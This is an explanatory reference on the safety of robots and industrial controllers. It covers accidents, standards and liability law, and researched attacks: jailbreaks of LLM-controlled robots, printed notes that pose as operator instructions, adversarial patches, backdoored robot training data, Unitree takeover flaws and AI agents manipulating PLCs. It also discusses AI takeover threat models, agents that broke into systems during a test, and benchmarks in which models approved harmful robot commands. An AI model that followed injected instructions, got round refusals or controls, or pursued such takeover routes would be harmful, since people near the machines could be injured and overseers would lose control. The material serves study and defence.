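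Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that workplace injury rates fell in US areas where the use of industrial robots grew faster. A typical difference in robot use (one standard deviation) corresponded to a drop of about 1.2 cases a year per 100 workers. This effect is much larger than the deaths in Layne's count, but the robots mostly worked behind fences, so the finding provides little evidence about humanoids.

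Several well-documented accidents have involved faulty perception. In November 2023 a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a man who was checking its sensor, apparently because it had mistaken him for a box. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and the person behind the wheel was looking at a phone, so no independent layer of protection was working.

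Moving to a safe state can be the wrong response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, and the override would have needed to detect the person under the car. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that good engineering can make such failures rare.

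No agency appears to publish a separate count of injuries caused by humanoid robots, and most of these robots have worked for only a short time, often on a stage or under close supervision. The small number of reported injuries therefore doesn't show that the robots are safe.

The most detailed public allegations about the safety of humanoid robots come from a lawsuit against Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure dismissed him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

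Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) summarises Gruendel's complaint against Figure. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, left a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missed an employee. Gruendel also claims that Figure dropped a project to certify the robot's emergency stop, removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked, and cut back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

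Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. In the complaint, Gruendel says he received a raise and a good review within weeks of his dismissal, which fits poorly with Figure's explanation. In Figure's favor, he had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a June 2025 post about its batteries.

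A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are. The suit relies partly on section 1102.5 of California's labour code, which protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, according to a legal analysis by DDG. Gruendel could therefore win by showing that he had good grounds for concern and lost his job for voicing it. The force figures, if correct, show what the robot can do in a collision, but not how often it would hit someone. Test reports and incident logs would be better evidence of both.

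### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its current edition came out in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine because a bare arm has no gripper, workpiece or task. Part 2 is for the companies that build the arm into a working cell. It now includes the rules for robots sharing space with people, which were previously in TS 15066. The standard does not apply to consumer products or to places where the public has access.

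It also doesn't deal with robots that can fall over. When ISO considered a new standard for balancing robots, the proposal described a gap between existing standards. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft and needed at least one wider vote before publication. A second part, on how to install such robots safely for a particular job, will follow. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the first part as a European standard.

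Even the finished standard will leave out many humanoids. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict the public, and it doesn't apply to robots whose speed and direction a remote operator fully controls. Most humanoids are sold for uses outside factories and warehouses. A humanoid that dances in a shopping centre or folds laundry in a flat would need a different standard.

Companies can usually choose whether to follow these standards. In the EU, though, a machine that meets a standard the European Commission has formally listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show directly that the machine meets those requirements.

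### European law

Four dates matter most for robots and other machines in the EU.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover products sold after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the AI Act start for listed uses, including some safety systems in critical infrastructure |
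| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products; equivalent rules for machinery must apply by then |

Manufacturers must use the old directive until 19 January 2027, and only the new regulation applies from the next day, with no transition period, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

The regulation has several rules for machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act outside their "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, which should help investigators when the network is hard to interpret. These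 rules are an awkward fit for general-purpose robots, which are sold as not needing their tasks defined beforehand.

The strictest procedure applies to six categories of machinery. According to a summary by the European Parliament, two of them are safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can't assess these systems themselves, and an independent body must inspect them, as the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains.

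The term "self-evolving" clearly covers systems that keep learning in use, but it is unsettled whether it also covers a network whose parameters no longer change once the robot leaves the factory. Industry associations cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement, arguing that there is good reason to require independent assessment of machines with AI safety functions. In early 2026, the associations dropped the AI part of their request and continued to seek a delay only for the cybersecurity rules.

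In July 2026 the EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, such as data-quality checks, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. A machine with an AI-based person detector would have had to satisfy both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the Act and instructs the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that studies occupational risks, notes that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

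For about 18 months, an AI safety system in a new machine will need an independent inspection even though the detailed AI requirements may not exist yet. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act if those appear first.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system used only for automation, convenience or better performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The VLA model that moves a robot's arms could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if a conventional scanner and controller protect the people nearby. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the learned model out of the safety function, which is good engineering practice. The narrower definition is riskier if a company describes a model as mere automation but relies on it to keep the robot from hitting people.

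AI systems that help run infrastructure can come under the AI Act directly. For instance, those that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. CISA's guidance is stricter in advising against letting language models make safety decisions, but it is voluntary.

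The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles, military machines and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's electrical or radio-equipment laws. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot for the home counts as a household appliance under this exclusion, and the answer could decide which safety rules its maker has to meet.

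Liability law applies after an injury. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853), software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person must show a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

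If an update within the maker's control makes a home robot drop a hot pan on its owner, the maker is liable even if the robot was safe when it left the factory. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update the robot needs to stay safe. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so if a robot wrecks a factory's equipment, the factory will have to rely on its contract or on national law. Robots sold on or before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which do not clearly treat software as a product.

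### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's approval requirements for machinery. The workplace-safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on its machine-guarding rule and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, as AIPlusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* describes. Standards such as R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, are voluntary, but inspectors and courts use them to judge what a careful employer would have done.

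These duties fall on the employer, not the robot's maker. An injured worker can usually claim compensation from the employer without proving fault but can't sue it, so lawsuits over robot injuries tend to target the manufacturer under state product liability law. A company that learns of a defect in a consumer robot must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if the defect could create a substantial hazard. The federal government supervises self-driving cars more closely, because their operators must report crashes and the road-safety regulator can force a recall.

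China also relies largely on general laws. Its Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products and requires them to warn users or recall the product if they discover a defect after the sale. Courts can award punitive damages if a producer knowingly sold a defective product that caused death or serious injury. Chinese standards for industrial robots have followed earlier editions of ISO 10218. In late 2025 the industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoids and embodied AI. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, and many of those robots perform in front of crowds in China. The committee's standards could therefore affect the safety of more people over the next few years than ISO 25785-1, which applies only where the public is kept out.

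## How robots and industrial controllers can be attacked

Scanners, speed limits and override programs protect people from a machine's mistakes. An attacker may deliberately cause a mistake or switch the protection off. They can target the AI model that chooses a robot's actions, the robot's own computer and network connections, or the programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs a plant's equipment. Researchers have successfully carried out all three kinds of attack on real hardware, though mostly on machines they owned in rooms they controlled.

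### Instructions, signs and printed patterns

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a dangerous request it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the first program to write jailbreaks for robots automatically. One language model writes a prompt, often a piece of fiction, and the robot's model responds. A second model scores how harmful the response is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry out the commands in it. The first model then uses those scores to write another prompt, for up to ten rounds. The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a person, and made five attempts at each.

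| System | Attacker's access | Direct request | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driving model, tested on video clips | full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | partial | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5 | voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

These language models are old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current robots. A more lasting problem is that a command's potential for harm depends on the surroundings. "Walk forward one metre" is harmless in an empty room and dangerous if someone is in the way. After the Go2 refused a harmful request, repeating the request with less detail about its purpose worked in 34 of 35 attempts. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes jailbreaks as requiring heavy computation and significant access to the model, but rewording the Go2 request required neither.

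A separate sensor that stops the robot regardless of its instructions is a better defence than the model's refusals, provided the model can't turn the sensor off. Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to disable its own obstacle avoidance.

An attacker may be able to misdirect a robot by leaving a printed note where it works. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* by putting notes on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They ran 5,670 trials, using photographs of the table rather than a moving robot. The notes misdirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of attacks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Notes that looked like ordinary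 labels never worked, but notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials.

The models differed both in how often they took notice of a note and in how often they then followed it. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of its explanations and followed it in 76.7% of those cases, and

$$0.351 \times 0.767 \approx 0.27$$

Qwen mentioned the note less often (24.2%) and followed it in only 20.7% of those cases.

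Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, while telling the model to ignore text in the scene still left GPT-4o with a 6.7% attack rate. But many robots have to read labels and warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten note that the paint on a toy was wet and put the toy in a box. It then refused a harmless job because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Masking text would prevent that refusal but also hide the warning about the paint.

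An attacker with full access to a vision-language-action (VLA) model can also compute a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the object. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran 2,000 trials on a real tabletop arm doing five jobs, including stacking cubes and pouring liquid. Average success fell from 71.6% to 23.0% with a patch in view. Retraining the part of the model that processes images to keep its attention on the task brought success back up to 67.4%. In simulation, the retrained model also withstood patches computed specifically against it, but a different kind of pattern might still work.

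These patches mostly make a robot fail. An attacker who can add recorded demonstrations to the training data can control the robot more precisely by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, altered 4% of the demonstrations so that a blue cube on the table and a particular word in the instruction would trigger a different job. They report 200 trials on a real arm. With the trigger present, the arm carried out the attacker's whole sequence half the time. Without it, the arm did its normal job in 60% of attempts. They also tested a printed patch, and the arm failed 42.5% of the time, but the patch's effect is unclear because this figure includes failures that would have happened anyway.

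Defences against the backdoor worked poorly. In simulation, adding noise to the images made no difference, and screening instructions with a language model cut the attack's success rate only from 75% to 55%. A protective instruction stopped the attack completely, but it also stopped the robot from doing any normal task. Controlling who can add training data is probably easier than removing a backdoor later. Poisoning 4% of a 10,000-hour collection would take 400 hours of false recordings, which would be hard to add unnoticed. The smaller datasets that companies use to adapt a model to one job would be easier targets.

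### The robot's own software and network

An attacker who takes over a robot's computer can control the robot without having to mislead its AI model, and can also use its cameras and microphones. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how some Unitree robots connect to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots relied on built-in encryption keys that Makris had already published, and they didn't check what they received before running it. An infected robot could also find and infect others nearby.

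The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had earlier found an undeclared remote-access service in an older robot dog, the Go1, and told Axios that the service could have been deliberate or the result of sloppy programming (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

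*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws, both in the Go2. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known use by attackers. Researchers examine Unitree's robots more often than its competitors' because they are cheap and easy to buy, so these findings don't mean that they are less secure.

Unitree handled a disclosure in August 2026 much better. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Laflamme found a way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range using Unitree's cloud service. The service would unlock any G1's secret key for anyone with a free account because it didn't check who owned the robot. Unitree added the check by early August and paid Laflamme $5,000 for this and another flaw. But the attack also used faults in the robot's software, and The Hacker News (2026),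 in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, could not confirm that any software release fixes them.

Laflamme warns that an intruder could disable the G1's collision detection, which matters because the robot weighs about 40 kg. A safety program offers little protection if it runs on the computer the intruder controls, but a scanner with its own wired connection to the motors' power supply would still work. Owners can also keep robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Manufacturers can give each robot its own key and make it reject software without a valid digital signature.

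### Why a whole fleet can fail together

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that all Unitree robots use software derived from the same codebase, which is why the 2025 flaw affected four models. Shared online services create a similar risk. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that could command each other.

Suppose a company has 500 robots, and each has a 1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker, independently of the others. The company should expect to lose control of about five a year, and the chance of losing all 500 in one year is $0.01^{500}$, which is effectively zero. Now suppose the robots are individually secure but get their software from one update server, which has a 1% chance per year of being taken over. The company still loses an average of five robots a year, but it does so by losing all 500 at once about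 once a century. Staff who could recover five robots might be unable to deal with 500, just as Waymo's remote assistants couldn't keep up when a power cut caused many cars to request help at the same time.

Using several different AI models may help less than it seems. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed a patch using only one robot model, FastWAM, and tested it on four others in simulation. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, from 400 trials per model and condition.

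| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patterns did some harm, but the computed patch did much more, even to models whose internals the attacker had never used. An attacker could therefore prepare a patch on a freely available model and use it against a robot whose model is secret. The patch, a 25-centimetre square, worked best under the object the robot had to handle and was much weaker elsewhere on the table. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but these numbers come from simulation.

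Companies can limit failures that affect many robots at once by updating a few first and waiting before updating the rest. This catches faulty updates, but it won't stop an attacker who controls the update server unless the robots enforce the delay or require a signature from a key stored elsewhere. Central control can also speed up fixes. When Unitree corrected its cloud service, it blocked that route to all other people's G1s at once.

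### From a valid command to a lasting effect

Attacks on industrial plants used to require specialists who knew the equipment. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can replace some of that expertise. They connected four real programmable logic controllers (PLCs), made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. Each of five AI models attempted every pairing of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in all.

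Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live process readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered, within 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
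| Read valid data | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Overall, 31% of runs succeeded. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one with every combination of PLC and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Claude Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five.

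In 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but never achieved the lasting effect. The heated tank from the start of this reference shows why a valid command may not be enough. Suppose an attacker orders the steam valve fully open. The PLC repeats its program many times a second, so it soon overwrites the order with an opening calculated from the measured temperature, and the tank hardly warms. A higher setpoint would last longer, but the tank takes time to heat up, operators may notice, and an over-temperature trip may cut off the steam.

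The simulated processes had similar protection. In one, the agent had to hold the temperature above 130 °C, but the controller forced cooling above 135 °C. Another had four connected tanks, and the agent had to keep one nearly full and a second about half full. Only 11 of the 33 runs there that changed a relevant value succeeded.

Unfamiliar communication protocols also stopped many agents. All 60 runs on the Beckhoff PLC found its service, but only 12 read any valid data. When Zhou and colleagues used software PLCs that shared one common protocol, every run changed a relevant value. In a matched comparison, 64% of runs with more detailed process readings went on from a relevant change to the lasting effect, compared with 44% of runs with less detailed readings. Unusual equipment therefore slows attackers, but it is a weak defence on its own and will probably slow newer models less.

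Zhou and colleagues suggest letting only approved computers connect to a programmable logic controller, rejecting changes that don't fit the current state of the process, and separating permission to read data from permission to change it. They haven't tested these defences.

### Isolated networks, plant knowledge and interlocks

The PLCBench agents started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Many plants keep their control network separate from the internet and office computers. This isolation can fail, and the Stuxnet malware still reached Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably on USB sticks, and damaged them by changing their speed. AI can also weaken isolation when a cloud system changes a plant's setpoints. An attacker who takes over that system gets its permissions and doesn't have to learn the PLC's protocol. The fixed limits on the setpoints then protect against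 attackers as well as mistakes.

Stuxnet's makers built it for a particular arrangement of equipment. The PLCBench agents worked out some details of their targets within an hour, so knowledge of the plant is becoming less of an obstacle. But the agents had a description of the process and accurate readings, and each process had only a few tanks, whereas a refinery has thousands of sensors and valves. The tests also included no operators, who at a refinery can switch to manual control when something looks wrong.

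They also included no independent safety system. Nobody can reprogram a hard-wired interlock, such as a pressure switch, over a network, but programmable safety controllers are more exposed. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, though the controllers shut the plant down and no injuries are known.

An interlock protects only against the conditions its designers chose. In another PLCBench process, the attack aimed to keep a tank both very full and hot. When the level rose too high, the built-in protection acted on the inlet and the drain but not the heater, and 19 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded. A hard-wired level switch with the same logic would not have acted on the heater either.

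## What control of machines adds to the risks from misaligned AI and concentrated power

An AI system that runs a robot or a power plant already has permission to give it commands, so it doesn't have to break in as a hacker would. That permission is dangerous if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. AI also depends on people to build, power and repair its hardware, and rulers depend on soldiers, police and workers to carry out their orders. Capable robots could remove both restraints. Today's robots are too limited to replace those people, but an AI could do serious damage long before robots can, because computers already control many factories, vehicles and parts of the power grid.

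### Why an AI that killed everyone might destroy itself

Some writers on AI risk imagine a powerful AI killing everybody without warning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that such an AI would probably doom itself. The argument has four steps:

1. AI runs on chips that wear out and need a constant supply of electricity.
2. People do essential work in making the chips and the electricity.
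3. An AI that killed those people would therefore stop running sooner or later.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them, so it has a strong reason not to kill those people.

The same reasoning applies to any attack that makes those people stop work or cut the power.

AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor lasts five to seven years. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half will have failed after three years without replacements. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, since power stations need fuel and repairs. A reader's comment under the post objects that it overlooks obvious partial solutions, such as running on solar panels and keeping most chips switched off as spares. These measures would keep an AI running for longer, but it would still need factories to make new chips.

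An AI's dependence on people restrains it only if it plans far ahead and understands that dependence. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, though it would have less reason to seek power. An AI could also overestimate how well it would manage without people.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-testing organisation METR, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that even a careful AI would have a reason to keep people working but not to leave them free. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

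### What robots would have to do

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Such systems would no longer be restrained by needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates when this might happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. The table draws on their examples.

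| Work | What robots would have to do without people |
|---|---|
| Power and networks | maintain power stations, climb poles, and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables |
| Robot repair | fix or replace worn-out robots at a bearable cost |
| Mining | do every remaining manual job at each mine that supplies a necessary material |
| Chip-making | run and repair the machines, including settings that only experienced engineers know |

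Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If the number is 30 million, AI would still need 300,000 people after machines took over 99% of the work, and machines would have to do 99.997% of it before 1,000 people were enough. Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1% for a long time, because it is often cheaper to pair a simple machine with a person who brings it parts and fixes it. The remaining jobs are also scattered, so if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

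But this restraint would weaken long before an AI could do without people entirely. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs the cooperation of whole industries in many countries. Cotra points out that if it needed only hundreds or thousands, it could rely on a small group of coerced people or willing defectors.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks robots' bodies, especially their hands, are also inadequate, and that robots break too often and cost too much to repair. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* agrees with Lee about hands,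 arguing that even superintelligent software would run into hard limits with current hardware.

There is evidence for both views. Robot models rarely succeed at unfamiliar tasks, and Tesla has delayed Optimus partly because its hands are not durable enough. Lee's point about repair matters a great deal for self-sufficiency. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the parts, a fifth of all robot work goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, all of it does.

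Chip-making may be even harder. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. The existing chips would wear out long before then. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge because automating chip plants is profitable, and that a more capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, though Lee doubts this could happen quickly.

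### Paying, persuading and deceiving people

An AI without a robot can ask a person to act for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, say in the online supplement to their book (*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*) that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask for help. They compare it to crime bosses who run their empires from prison, and they think it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human allies could rent servers and property for an AI.

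AI agents can already easily hire people for physical tasks through Rent A Human, a website described in Jacobin's *Who Wants to Rent a Human?* (2026). In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones until it had enough robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully automated factories.

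AI Impacts answers that controlling everyone with the necessary skills, spread across the world, is much harder than persuading a small group. This is a good response to the claim that robots don't matter, but human helpers could still be dangerous, because a few deceived people could be enough for a single attack. Running power stations and chip factories for years afterwards, however, would require many people to keep obeying an AI they knew had attacked them. Robots therefore add more to an AI's ability to do without people after an attack than to its ability to carry one out.

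### Whether people would notice and stop it

In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee doubts that an AI could secretly build a robot army, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. A large factory needs permits, he says, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and small hidden workshops could not make heavy weapons. AI Impacts adds that an AI would be easier to catch practising chip-making than lying about its goals.

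Karnofsky's scenario avoids most of these obstacles because companies put AI in charge of cars, robots and perhaps weapons for their own reasons. The factories then have permits and paying customers, and nobody has cause for alarm until the AI systems turn against people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the longer an AI takes to become highly capable, the more robots there will be for it to seize. Today's fixed factory arms and entertainment humanoids would not be much use in a takeover.

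People can also switch robots off or cut the power to their chargers, but this becomes harder if they depend on the robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from hostile control. It adds that after an attack there might be too few trained people to repair the damage, because robots had taken over the repair work.

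Vermeer and colleagues nonetheless expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They are most worried about robots that combine human-level AI with mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. They recommend banning combinations of abilities that are too dangerous, requiring minimum levels of security, and designing robots for specialised jobs. A warehouse robot that can only carry shelves, for example, is of little use to an attacker who needs a power line repaired.

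Even imperfect off-switches can help by making it harder for an AI to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that many classic accounts of AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If every route is difficult, an AI has more to lose by trying, and cooperation may serve its goals better.

### Damage through systems that are already automated

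An AI that sabotages one city does not need to be self-sufficient, because people elsewhere will keep its chips running. A reader of Understanding AI gives the example of a warehouse where workers pack whatever items the software selects and send them to the address on the label. A navigation service could similarly direct thousands of drivers into traffic jams. In tests, AI agents have also used real controllers to push simulated industrial processes into harmful states.

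Vermeer and colleagues describe a scenario of a larger attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of American container shipping. The scenario assumes more driverless lorries and trains than exist today, but it does not require robots that can mine quartz or make chips.

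Causing human extinction would be much harder than sabotaging a port. According to The Sociable, another RAND report lists four things an AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, access to key computer-controlled physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. An AI would not need to survive without people to sabotage a port, so its dependence on them offers little protection against that kind of attack.

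Lee concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure, which he thinks is more useful than trying to prevent hostile AI. One of his readers objects that this would give up much of the economic benefit of automation, and would rather make AI safe enough to trust. The two approaches can work together, since the limits and independent safety systems that protect a plant from an AI's mistakes also help against an AI with bad goals.

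During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR's August 2026 investigation of the incident is evidence that software agents have acted outside their assigned bounds. The agents were not controlling robots, so the incident does not show how often a model would misuse a machine or whether it could operate one well enough to injure people.

### How models choose physical actions

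Researchers have tested whether models recognise physical danger and refuse harmful orders. Google DeepMind's robotics team created one of the largest sets of tests, ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The team generated questions from hospital injury reports and from edited photographs of homes and offices. In one example, a child is watching a recycling robot, which is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish.

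They also gave models a "constitution", a list of written rules. With the best rules, the models' judgements matched human ones 84.3% of the time. Long, detailed rules held up better than short ones when the underlying model was compromised.

One of their questions is directly about misalignment. It describes an AI with robot bodies that has been told to make as many paper clips as possible and may not refuse a request. The two possible answers are to take over the world economy or to use a reasonable amount of resources. But a model intent on taking over could still choose the harmless answer.

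*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. In the image test, the model receives a robot's limits, such as 10 kg for one arm and 20 kg for two, and must point to objects the robot can safely lift. The paper tested the leading models of September 2025.

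| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written description | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge whether an action is safe | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe the danger is after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Recognise danger in video instead of text | 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points lower for GPT-5 |
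| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

These models had a lot of information about injuries but were much worse at applying it to a particular scene and robot. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. All the models did better with more time to reason, and extra training on safety limits helped further.

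Recognising danger and refusing dangerous commands are separate problems. For *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots which tasks a robot should carry out. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and most approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Some models also treated people differently according to traits such as religion. No robot carried out the commands in these tests, and the models are now old.

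Other tests had similar results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews SafeAgentBench, in which models planning household tasks in a simulator refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused.

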